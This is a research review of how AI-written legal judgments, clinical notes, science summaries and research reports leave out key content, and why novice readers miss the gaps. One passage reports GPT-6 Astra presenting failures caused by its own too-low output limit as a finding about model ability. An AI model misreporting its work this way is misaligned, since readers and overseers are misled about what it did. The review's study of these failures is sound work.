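The National Appeal Chamber in Poland decides disputes about public contracts. Candidates for membership take a written exam, with two hours to write a judgment on an invented case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three models in the 2025 exam: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model. The models could search Polish statutes, rulings and commentaries, and the official committee marked their judgments. To pass, a candidate needs at least 50 marks out of 100 and no fundamental errors.

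| What the committee marked | Maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment | 20 | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| Legal provisions | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Logic | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Language and style | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 37 | 30 | 8 |

All three models scored zero for legal provisions, but they made different mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Bielik mostly repeated provisions already mentioned in the exam question and left out much of the law the case needed. GPT-4.1 also cited past rulings that had little to do with the dispute. Claude misapplied several provisions and cited some that do not exist. Claude's result was formally correct, but its reasoning did not support that result.

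The models also had trouble identifying the legal issue. GPT-4.1 analysed a problem that did not arise from the facts, and Bielik confused a rule about adding documents to a bid with the question of whether the bid met the requirements. GPT-4.1 did better at finding details stated in the documents. In a separate test on 101 cases, it was about 98% accurate at picking out formal details such as dates and fees.

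Karp and colleagues call the style of the two larger models' judgments exceptional, but the committee's mark of 7 out of 10 suggests that it was less impressed, and it thought the legal vocabulary was limited. Still, the judgments looked convincing at first, even to the committee, and GPT-4.1's closely resembled a professional's. The judgments misled GPT-4o more completely. Even with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave the three judgments between 85 and 90 marks, including 28 out of 30 for legal provisions in each case.

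That exam had one case, and each model submitted one judgment. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) collected much more evidence in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning*, using 21 questions from the written part of the Japanese bar exam from 2021 to 2023. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus each answered every question three times, once with no help, once with sample answers to other questions, and once with both sample answers and the text of relevant statutes. Seven law faculty experts, one for each subject, marked the 189 answers.

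The average mark was 25.6 out of 100. In the real exam, a mark below 25 means immediate failure. The experts rated 10 answers as good, 17 as adequate and the rest as poor. Answers on the Civil Code, which covers contracts, scored lowest, with averages from 0.7 to 18.3 depending on the model and the help it received.

The experts wrote comments on 104 of the answers, and in 33 of these they criticised how the model had applied the law to the facts. When the models had the statutes as well as the sample answers, comments about missing or incorrect statutes fell from 34% of the commented answers to 17%, but comments about weak application to the facts fell only from 31% to 28%. An answer can state the right rule and still not connect it to the case. For example, it might explain that a tenant must owe no rent but not say how this affects the florist, who owes £300.

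The comments probably understate how often this happened, because they were optional. Only one expert marked each subject, so the results don't show how much another expert would have disagreed. Choi and colleagues warn against comparing the marks directly with those of real candidates, because the experts could not reproduce the official marking exactly.

### Why the results differ

The tests differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison can isolate the cause.

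| Study | Task | How graders judged the answers | Human answers for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas and colleagues | Student questions on US contract law | Chose the better of two | Yes | AI preferred about 75% of the time |
| Vals | US legal research | Scored against a reference answer | Yes | AI 74–78%, lawyers 69% |
| Karp and colleagues | One Polish judgment | Marked on official exam criteria | No | 8 to 37 out of 100 |
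| Choi and colleagues | Long Japanese bar questions | Marked in the style of the exam | No | Average of 25.6 out of 100 |

An AI answer can be chosen over a person's and still lose marks for being incomplete, because choosing the better answer doesn't measure how much it leaves out. For example, if AI answers contained 60% of the key points and professors' answers contained 45%, the AI would usually win, but its answers would still miss 40% of the points. Similarly, in the Vals results, the AI products were more accurate than the lawyers but still lost about a fifth of the marks for accuracy.

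Grading against a list of required points can lower a mark considerably, as it did for the answer about lottery winnings in Shi and colleagues' test. But a list would probably lower the marks of hurried professors too, and the lawyers in the Vals study did worse than AI when graders had reference answers. The grading method therefore explains why a high win rate doesn't prove that answers are complete, but not why the models failed the exams.

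The length and difficulty of the task probably explain more. The longest question about invented facts in the contracts study has about 150 words, and an answer of about 90 words was enough. One part of a Japanese question, about a contract for matsutake mushrooms, has 700 to 800 words in English, and the candidate has to decide which facts matter and write a structured argument. This explanation fits the experts' comments on weak application to the facts and the finding from the LEGIT judgments that models raise broad issues but miss the detailed ones beneath them. Salinas and colleagues found almost no drop in the AI's win rate when questions involved invented facts, so models don't seem to be bad at applying law to facts in every case. They may do worse when there are many facts and several issues depend on them. To test this directly, researchers would need to vary the length of the questions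 while keeping the law the same.

There is good evidence that local law matters too. First-year US contract law appears in many textbooks and websites, and Gemini seems to have learned it well. NotebookLM, which had the casebook, won only 40% of its comparisons with Gemini, and only 42% on questions that the casebook could answer. The Japanese answers were much less reliable about their sources. About 15% of their references to statutes and 67% of their references to past cases were false. In the Vals study, scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 of these and ChatGPT did no worse on them. When asked which states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance, none of the three legal AI tools mentioned Colorado, one of the three states in the reference answer.

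Giving models the local law helped only modestly. Adding the statutes to the sample answers raised Claude 3 Opus's average on the Japanese exam from 30.4 to 37.1, but raised the averages of o3 and GPT-4o by only about one mark. In Poland, the models could search the relevant law and still scored zero for their use of it. A lack of local knowledge therefore partly explains the poor answers, but the models also had difficulty choosing and applying the law available to them.

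Local rules about form add another difficulty. The Polish committee objected to missing signatures and the wrong number of judges, formal requirements that would never apply to a short answer to a student. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, a 2025 study of Indian legal exams, left drafting out of its main comparison because of strict rules on layout. It reports that graders considered a pilot AI draft "not evaluable" because it had so many formal defects.

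The age of the models explains some of the low marks, especially in Japan. Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024 and the GPT-4o version from November 2024, and today's models are far stronger. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 was much better than GPT-4o at asking clients for missing facts, so an average of 25.6 is a poor estimate of what a current model would score.

But age can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which failed in Poland, came out in the same year as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did well with the professors. Salinas and colleagues suggest that their results were better than some earlier ones partly because they used models that reason before answering. Reasoning probably helped, and their LLM judge rated a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash higher with reasoning than without. However, o3 also reasons before answering, and it averaged only about 30 on the Japanese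 exam.

The data therefore best support the explanation that long, complicated facts combined with less familiar law led to the poor results, and that older models made them worse. Real candidates pass these exams, but neither exam study had lawyers answer the same questions for the same graders, so the marks don't measure how large the gap between AI and lawyers was.

The contracts study could be extended to measure omissions with little extra work. The professors had already written a sample answer to every question. A few of them could turn these answers into lists of key points, then mark both the AI answers and their colleagues' answers against those lists. That would show whether the AI answers did better because they included more of the important points or for some other reason.

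## The same failure in medicine and research

A doctor's note can leave out an allergy, and a summary of a drug trial can leave out which patients took part. As with the florist's summary, everything they include may be true.

### Notes drafted by AI scribes

An AI scribe is a program that drafts a clinical note from a recorded consultation. The clinician signs the note, and whoever treats the patient next relies on it. Suppose a patient with a cough mentions that penicillin once gave her hives. The note could describe the cough, the examination and the treatment correctly but leave out the hives, and the next doctor to read it might prescribe penicillin.

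Kernberg and colleagues (2024), Anderson and colleagues (2025) and Biro and colleagues (2025) each audited scribes' notes and found more omissions than any other kind of error. Omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. These percentages don't show how often a note leaves something out. If a scribe made only one error in a thousand notes and that error was an omission, omissions would still make up 100% of its errors. The percentages also depend on what the auditors counted as missing, which is harder to settle than whether a dose is wrong.

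*One note in three*, a 2026 census from the same team as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, put the same 142 consultations through three AI scribes that clinicians already use. One product writes notes in two styles, so there were 565 notes. Of these, 31.3% had at least one verified failure, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The figure falls to 24.8% if you exclude invented identity details and dates, which the patient's record would normally supply.

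The census counted omissions and commission errors together. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the three products also made the commission error of describing physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, rewriting what the patient said as something the clinician had found. For example, a patient's remark that her ankle was swollen might become swelling seen on examination.

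The share of AI notes that omit something important could be lower than 31.3%, because that figure also counts inventions. It could also be higher, because the researchers think their strict method probably undercounts omissions.

### What clinicians leave out of their own notes

The same researchers also audited notes that clinicians wrote. They used two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, which pair consultation transcripts with these notes. Developers often treat such notes as the correct answer and score a scribe's note against them.

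All 98 usable notes differed materially from their own transcripts, even though the audit had instructions not to penalise valid paraphrases. PriMock57 notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies each, and ACI-Bench notes averaged 7.1. Including minor discrepancies, the 53 PriMock57 notes had 1,030, 345 of them critical. Missing facts were the largest category, at 56%, so omissions were the main problem in clinicians' notes as well.

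Outright errors came next, followed by cases where a note made a tentative statement sound certain. One clinician told a patient "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise), but the note recorded a definite diagnosis. GPT-4 Turbo's summary of the flag case contained a similar mistake.

The 31.3% for AI scribes and the 100% for clinicians don't show that the scribes are better, because the two figures come from different methods. The audit of clinicians' notes checked whether each fact in the conversation was recorded, and a good clinician leaves many of them out on purpose. The researchers say this is a stricter standard than adequate documentation. A fair comparison would require marking both kinds of note from the same consultations against the same list of key points.

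The audit does show that a clinician's note is a poor list of key points. If the clinician forgot to write down the hives, a scribe can leave them out without losing marks, and may lose marks for including them. Dou and colleagues' scoring of case summaries had the same weakness.

Doctors may also disagree about which missing facts matter, as the astrophysicists did about the contents of a summary. When two advanced models graded the importance of the same clinical details without guidance, their agreement was barely above chance, at 0.177 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Two other models reached 0.662 with a written rubric, though they graded a different set of details. A clinician from outside the study then used the rubric to grade 12 findings from the census. Nine of the clinician's grades matched exactly, and the other three were one grade off. The sample is small, but it suggests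 that graders can agree on how serious a gap is if they have a written standard.

Clinical notes repeat some facts, which gives them a protection that a short legal summary lacks. After the researchers corrected the clinicians' notes, 32% of the facts they looked for appeared in more than one place. Among critical facts that a scribe might plausibly get wrong, the share was 51.6%. If the hives are missing from the patient's history, the treatment plan may still list penicillin as a drug to avoid.

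This protection is unreliable because a reader may look only in the section where the fact should be. In an example the researchers wrote, the examination section omits an important finding but still reads normally. The doctor's conclusion, under another heading, refers to the finding as if the examination section had included it.

Clinicians reviewing a note have some chance of noticing an omission. In a separate study, Biro and colleagues planted errors in notes, and the reviewing physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Language models doing the same job are much worse at finding missing clinical facts than false ones.

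### Summaries of science that drop the limits

A scientific finding has limits, just as a legal holding has conditions. It applies to the people who took part, at the dose they received, and with whatever uncertainty the statistics leave. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined nearly 5,000 AI summaries of scientific texts to see whether models keep these limits. Grawitch explains in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that they counted a summary as overgeneralised if its claim was broader than the original's, which could happen in three ways.

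| Original finding | Summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 23% of participants reported an effect | People report the effect | The number and the limit to participants disappeared |
| Participants reported lower anxiety after the treatment | The treatment reduces anxiety | A result from one study became a general truth |
| The results may be relevant to clinical practice | Clinicians should use the treatment | A description became a recommendation |

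The first change is a clear omission. The second can be an omission or a commission error, depending on how the study was designed. If it had no control group, the treated patients might have felt better anyway, and the summary would claim an effect that the study couldn't show. The third is closer to a commission error, because the original contains no such recommendation.

Many widely used models broadened claims in these ways, even when prompted to be accurate, and newer models seemed especially prone to it. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of some full-length medical articles with summaries that experts wrote for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for clinicians. The AI summaries were substantially more likely to contain broad generalisations.

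Grawitch accepts that the models changed the wording but doubts that the changes were all mistakes. Peters and Chin-Yee compared most summaries with abstracts, largely from leading medical journals, and abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper. Scientists go much further in discussion sections, where they explain what a result might mean and why it matters. Readers expect a summary to do some of this too. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader claims were true, so a reasonable inference counted against a model as much as an exaggeration did. Grawitch adds that their own discussion section goes beyond the narrow comparisons they made.

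This is a good argument against counting every change of tense. If several large trials have shown that a drug lowers blood pressure, a summary that says "lowers" instead of "lowered" won't mislead anyone. It is a weaker defence of summaries that leave out numbers and patient groups, because a reader who doesn't know the figure was 23% can't judge whether the broader claim is reasonable. Statistical results were also among the things the physicians in Trienes and colleagues' experiment most wanted to see.

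The comparison with NEJM Journal Watch also partly answers the objection, because its writers were producing summaries too and still generalised less. Journal Watch is the right standard for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug, although Grawitch regards it as another narrow one because the service is for clinicians. Someone reading about the drug out of curiosity needs less detail, so the number of overgeneralised summaries probably overstates how many would mislead a general reader. It is a better guide to how many would mislead a doctor.

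Evidence about later models is limited. Grawitch ran the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models did not reliably produce the same generalisations. Grawitch calls this test anecdotal. It used only one article, and because that article was about overgeneralisation, it may have made the models more careful. The result is a reason to repeat the full experiment with current models, but it doesn't show that they have stopped dropping qualifiers.

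### Questions about a scientist's own paper

Someone who wrote a paper is usually best placed to notice what an answer about it leaves out. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) used this in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* to study an AI system that answers questions about scientific papers. First, three scientists with 15 to 40 years of research experience judged answers about their own papers. The team analysed 68 questions and answers and sorted the errors into 20 patterns in seven categories. The researchers then observed and interviewed ten other scientists and engineers as they judged answers about their own papers.

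One answer closely resembles the florist's summary. The question was how a team had tested an array of microphones before putting it into regular use. The answer gave the place and year of a test that had gone normally, with only 8 of the 185 microphones needing replacement. The expert called it "accurate but incomplete". It left out the main test, which had come first and had taught the team most of what it learned about improving the equipment. An engineer planning a similar array would learn that few microphones had failed, but not that the team had run a more useful test.

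A model developer on the project also labelled this answer as lacking detail and missing crucial information. The expert was more specific, identifying a mistake about the order of the tests as well. A user who read the developer's label would know to distrust the answer, but only someone who knew the history could say what to add.

The ten scientists in the second phase noticed errors of correctness and completeness without help. Martin-Boyle and colleagues then gave them the list of error types, which seemed to help them find problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle hallucinations and citation errors. So for these readers, a missing point could be easier to notice than a false detail, probably because authors know their paper's main points but may not remember every reference in it. Novices usually don't know the main points, so they may find a missing point harder to notice than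 a false detail.

The researchers wanted to classify errors rather than estimate their frequency, so the work doesn't give a rate of omissions to compare with the figures for law. But it does give a reason to distrust some other evaluations, because people without expertise in the subject could have marked the answer about the microphones as correct. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a survey of studies in which people evaluated computer-generated text, and only 28% of those studies had used experts in the subject.

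### Research work at Epoch AI

Summaries and short answers are only a small part of most professional work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested whether models can do the jobs of its own staff. In November 2026, none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). People graded the work, giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on an index that Epoch compiles from many standard tests.

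The models had trouble picking out the key findings in research tasks. They also tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to review its own report may not reveal that it emphasised the wrong result. However, two of the Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

An earlier round of tests, published in October, shows what emphasising the wrong result can look like. It used six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model's score was the share of rubric items its work met, based on what Epoch would assess in an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% each (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

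In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Even if every number in such a report were correct, a reader who wasn't told that the limit caused the failures would conclude that the models were much weaker than they are.

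Including more information doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style when it designed a graphic, but its chart was so crowded that it communicated poorly. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. Readers can miss the point of a crowded chart even when the chart includes it, and counting the key points included would not detect this.

A score of 65% can also overstate how much of the job a model has done. Hong and colleagues note that the models may have earned their marks on the easier rubric items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it, so a person still had to find and fix the mistakes. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data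 analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

Even so, progress is fast. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the two rounds used the same tasks and marking, Claude Fable's average rose by 17 points between versions 5.1 and 5.2, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra. General claims about whether AI can pick out key findings will therefore go out of date quickly, and may already be wrong for one of the leading models.

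### How the fields differ

Three practical differences affect how easily someone can catch an omission and how much harm it does.

| Kind of work | Is there an agreed list of required content? | Can someone check the source? | Who bears the cost of an omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal summaries and advice | For some documents, but rarely for a client's question | Yes for a summary, but advice may have no single source | Mainly the client |
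| Clinical notes | Notes have usual headings, but no fixed list of facts | The clinician was there, but later readers may have only the note | Mainly the patient |
| Summaries of science | No, and experts in some fields disagree | Yes, if the reader can get the paper | Whoever acts on the finding |
| Research tasks at Epoch AI | Yes, the employer's rubric | Usually, in the data and the model's working files | The employer |

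Epoch has the clearest list because its staff do these tasks regularly and know what they would expect from a colleague. Its graders could mark a missing finding as a failure without debating whether it mattered. Doctors and scientists can write a rubric too, but they have to consider what the text is for. A specialist may need a detail that would only distract the patient's regular doctor. In law, a standard checklist can work for a case file, but a question like the florist's needs its own list, and whoever writes it has to work out most of the answer.

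Sources are easiest to check when the reader has the whole text or was present for the events. A clinician who signs a note on the day of the visit may remember the hives without playing back the recording, but a doctor who reads the note a year later may not know that the patient ever mentioned them. Someone who reads a summary of a trial can look up the number of participants in the paper, if they think to.

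Legal advice is harder to check because it may have no single source, and the rules differ between countries and states. This is what most distinguishes law from medicine, but only by degree, since doctors also need knowledge that isn't in the transcript. Law also has one advantage, because an opponent looks for gaps when a dispute goes to court, whereas nobody in a medical consultation has the job of challenging the note.

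An omission usually harms someone other than the person who could most easily have noticed it. The clinician knows what the patient said, but the patient may receive the wrong drug. A lawyer might see at once that the florist needs to pay the £300, but the florist owes the rent if nobody mentions it. Epoch is unusual because it both marks the work and suffers from any mistakes in it, so it has the knowledge to look for missing findings and a good reason to do so.

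## Why novices do not notice what is missing

Epoch's graders could see that a finding was missing because they knew what a colleague's report would contain. To detect an omission, a reader has to expect the text to contain something and notice that it isn't there.

A solicitor who reads the florist's summary of the bakery case expects a condition or two, because leases that let a tenant leave early usually attach some. She looks for one about rent, doesn't find it, and opens the judgment. The florist has never studied such a lease and doesn't know to expect conditions. The summary covers the notice, the email, the move and the result, which make a complete story without any conditions, so the florist doesn't look for one or check the judgment.

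A false statement at least gives the reader something to react to. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) asked 63 computer engineering students how they recognise hallucinations. Just over half of the useful comments described judging an answer by its appearance. Of those, nearly half mentioned answers that seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected, and almost a fifth mentioned answers that were too general, too long, trivial or off the point. A vague answer may make a student suspect that something is missing, but the florist's summary is specific and relevant, so it lacks that warning sign.

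The other comments described some way of checking the answer. About 70% of these mentioned another source, such as lecture slides or a textbook, and 30% mentioned going back to the same model. Lecture slides can reveal an omission because a teacher has already chosen the key points. Asking the model again is less likely to reveal one, since Trienes and colleagues found that a model's priorities barely change between attempts. The survey question was about hallucinations, so the students may look for gaps more often than their answers suggest.

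### Ease of reading and the feeling of understanding

A reader who can't judge the content may go by how easy it was to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Smooth writing increases it, but so can clear print or a familiar subject.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether ease of reading affects belief. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "City A is in Country B". Some appeared in colours that were easy to read against a white background, and others in paler colours that were harder to read. The students judged statements true more often when the colour was easy to read. Colour has no bearing on whether such a statement is true, so the ease of reading must have influenced their judgement.

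The effect of colour is usually smaller than the effect of seeing a statement repeatedly. The students judged single statements, whereas an omission is a fault in a whole text. A reader who takes ease of reading as a sign of truth may well also take it as a sign that nothing is missing, but this experiment didn't test that.

A second line of research has found that people overestimate how well they understand the way things work. Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, their understanding of how 48 things worked, such as can openers and zips. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that people claimed less understanding after trying to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil called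 this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, and later researchers have found it in experts as well as novices.

Trying to explain something exposes a gap in a person's knowledge only if they reach a point they can't explain. The florist could explain how to leave the shop without hesitating: send an email, wait six months and hand back the keys. The summary omits a step, but the florist doesn't know that step exists, so the explanation seems complete. Explaining why the court ruled for the bakery would be harder, because the landlord must have made an argument and the summary leaves it out.

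*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, predicts that AI will strengthen such illusions. People may believe they know whatever they can easily look up, and they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source. Experiments with AI users only partly support this prediction.

### Which legal advice laypeople would act on

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) with advice from three UK lawyers. The 18 questions covered traffic, planning and property law and were based on real ones from an online forum. Each participant read all 18, nine with ChatGPT's answer and nine with a lawyer's, and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

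| Experiment | Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

The small difference in the middle row could easily be due to chance. In a third experiment, 110 other people tried to tell lawyers' answers from AI answers. Given one of each, they would have picked out the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

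The preference for ChatGPT is consistent but small, at half a point or less. It is at least as important that people without legal training were fairly confident about acting on one-paragraph advice from either source, though they had no way to check it. Schneiders and colleagues didn't assess the accuracy of the answers, so the ratings don't show whether preferring ChatGPT was a mistake.

Some of the answers do show what a participant could have missed. In one question, a homeowner was building a metal fence when the council refused planning permission and insisted on plain timber. The lawyer explained that a fence needs no permission if it meets certain height requirements, whatever its colour or material. Stricter rules may apply in a national park or conservation area, or if the house is a listed building. ChatGPT advised the homeowner to comply with the council and consult a professional.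 It mentioned conservation areas but left out the general rule, so a homeowner with a lawful fence might have taken it down.

In another question, a landlord had told a tenant a dog was fine and later pointed to a "no pets" clause. ChatGPT said the landlord's consent could have changed the agreement if the tenant had evidence of it. The lawyer added that some leases allow changes only in writing, and that the Supreme Court has held such clauses to be binding. That point could decide the case against the tenant. The lawyer left out consumer law and a housing charity, both of which ChatGPT mentioned.

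Each participant saw only one answer to each question. Someone who read ChatGPT's advice about the dog had no reason to wonder whether the lease required changes in writing, and could reasonably rate the advice highly. They would have noticed the gap if they had seen the lawyer's answer next to it.

Processing fluency doesn't easily explain why ChatGPT did better. Its answers were shorter than the lawyers', at 124 words on average against 170, but they were harder to read. They scored 72 on Lix, a measure based on long words and long sentences, and the lawyers' scored 57. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complicated language for good advice. (Length can't be the reason either, as it may have been for the law professors.)

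The wording of the rating may also have put the lawyers at a disadvantage. Lawyers often give both sides of an argument and warn that the result is uncertain, as the lawyer did about the dog. Readers will feel less confident about acting on "this is a hard argument to make" than on a firm statement, even when the doubt is justified. The florist might well rate "you can leave if you give six months' notice" above "you can leave only if you also owe no rent, so check your account first", even though the second answer is better because it makes the florist hesitate.

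### Knowledge gained from a summary

A person could build expectations by reading about a subject before relying on any answer. In *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) tested how well AI summaries serve this purpose, using seven experiments with 10,462 participants. According to New Mexico State University, where Yun works, they preregistered all seven, meaning they committed to a plan before collecting the data.

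*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first four experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. One group learned how to do this from ChatGPT and the other from a Google search, and everyone then wrote advice for the friend. The third compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview on how to live a healthier lifestyle. In the fourth, new participants rated the resulting advice.

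In *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, Melumad (2025) reports that people who had learned from AI spent less time learning and put less thought into their advice. The advice they wrote was shorter and more generic, with fewer facts. Readers who didn't know how the writers had learned found it less informative and less helpful, and were less likely to follow it.

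To test whether ChatGPT had simply given people less information, the second experiment presented 1,979 participants with the same information either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The people who read the summary still gained shallower knowledge. Melumad thinks this is because searching forces people to read, interpret and combine sources for themselves.

Adding links to the AI's answers didn't solve the problem, because participants had little motivation to open them once they had a summary. The source usually contains the missing condition, but someone who thinks the summary is complete has little reason to look for it.

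The people who used AI felt that they had learned less. This result counts against the idea that AI gives people an inflated sense of understanding. They seem to have realised, at least roughly, that their knowledge was thin, but a person can know that without knowing where the gaps are. The florist might admit to knowing little about leases and still not think to ask about rent.

These experiments measured the advice people wrote, which reflects effort as well as knowledge. Participants received the same pay whatever they wrote, and those who felt little involvement with the subject may have written less than they knew. Hedrih reports that the results also held for topics that mattered to participants personally, which reduces this concern. But nobody counted how many key points each group knew or tested whether participants could find an omission in a new text.

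### Business users who knew the missing fact

People might notice more if they were suspicious. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals strong reasons to be suspicious. All ten used marketing data in their work, but none had professional experience of programming or data science. They reviewed eight analyses by Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, of 27 weeks of sales data from an invented television company. They saw a plain-language account of the methods and results instead of the code.

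A highlighted note beside each analysis warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, then list its shortcomings, including any steps it had left out. The basic pay was $8, and the three best performers would receive another $6.

The ten people found many kinds of real flaws, including technical ones. But at least one person missed each flaw, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. They were more likely to point out errors in an analysis than omissions. For example, when the AI's task was to add new factors that might help predict sales, nobody named a factor it should have added.

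In an analysis of why sales had suddenly peaked on certain dates, the AI ignored holidays and seasons, and most participants didn't notice. People who work in sales know that holidays affect sales, and most of the participants would probably have mentioned holidays if asked why a shop sells more televisions in some weeks than in others. Virk and Liu conclude that the participants had difficulty applying what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting.

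Unlike the florist, who had never learned the missing condition, the business users had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it to work out what the analysis should contain. An analysis that discusses prices and promotions at length may lead readers to think about those topics and assess how well the AI handled them. A person who is a novice in only one part of a problem can therefore overlook a gap in the part they know well.

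Virk and Liu then showed new analyses to another 18 people, with the AI's method set out in clear steps. Sometimes they also listed two alternatives to each step. The clearer layout helped most with a flaw in one analysis, where the AI was asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of the ten people in the first survey had noticed this flaw, compared with eight of the nine who saw only the steps and four of the nine who also saw the alternatives.

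Trying only one price is partly an omission, and readers noticed it, so they can notice omissions under the right conditions. Here they could tell from the question what the answer should cover, and they only had to compare the two. The question about peak dates gave no such hint about holidays, and the florist's question about notice would not give one either.

The samples are too small for precise conclusions, and Virk and Liu didn't include data scientists for comparison. Data scientists might have missed some of the flaws too.

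### Experts and novices with the same AI agent

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) compared experts and novices in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They observed 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. Everyone had 30 minutes to complete the same task with an AI agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, that could write and run code. The researchers classified eight participants as experts and twelve as novices based on their answers to questions about their data science skills, not their job titles.

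The task came from a real hiring test. Participants had to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company, but the data didn't record who had left, as was stated in the instructions. To build the model, they had to invent a substitute for the missing information and explain what the result could and couldn't show.

Left to itself, the agent tended to use circular reasoning. Suppose it assumes that employees who send few emails are about to leave, then uses the number of emails to predict who will leave. The predictions will match the assumption with an accuracy of 90% or more, but they are useless to an employer. A report could describe the data and the accuracy correctly and still mislead readers by leaving out how the agent decided who counted as leaving. Of the 20 notebooks that participants submitted, 11 contained circular reasoning like this.

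Afterwards, the researchers asked participants about their work, including what their model predicted, what information it used, and whether its reasoning was circular. They also graded the notebooks for completeness and validity.

| Result | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Average score for validity | 59% | 50% |
| Ran the whole analysis and produced example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
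| Could explain what information their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Couldn't say whether the data recorded who had left | 3 of 8 | 5 of 12 |

On average, experts understood more than twice as much of their own work as novices did, but the novices' notebooks were about 15% more complete. Two designers submitted notebooks that met every requirement for completeness but scored zero for understanding. Two experts realised that their model was circular, but no novice did. A manager who judged the notebooks by whether they contained all the required parts would have ranked the novices higher.

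Expertise helped only those who used it. Three of the experts also scored zero for understanding. One gave the work to several AI agents at once, didn't look at what they were doing, and ran out of time before reading the result. This person presumably knew what a sound analysis should contain but never checked the notebook against that knowledge.

The time limit probably made the conflict between finishing and understanding look worse than it usually is. Job applicants had several days for the original test. The researchers could score the understanding of 18 participants across both groups. The seven who understood their work best completed about 30% of the required output on average, while the other eleven completed 76%. With a full day, those seven might have finished. The groups were also small, and participants rated their own expertise. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses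 for larger studies to test.

Participants' confidence in their output was more closely related to their attitude to AI than to the quality of their work. Those who were more willing to trust AI before the session were more confident at the end, with a correlation of 0.68, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid.

### Why doctors notice omissions

Physicians who reviewed Biro and colleagues' planted errors caught omissions about as often as other errors. This suggests that novices miss omissions mainly because they don't know what the text should contain, rather than because absent information is simply harder for people to see. A physician who reads that a patient needs antibiotics expects to find something about allergies, so its absence can be as noticeable as a wrong dose.

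The same explanation fits the scientists who noticed missing points in AI answers about their own papers. But a professional's signature doesn't make a text safe. Professionals can catch omissions as often as other errors and still miss most of the omissions. A doctor at the end of a long clinic may also read less carefully than one taking part in an experiment. And expertise in one subject may be of little use in another. A physician renting a shop for a new practice could make the same mistake as the florist.

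### What novices' ratings teach a model

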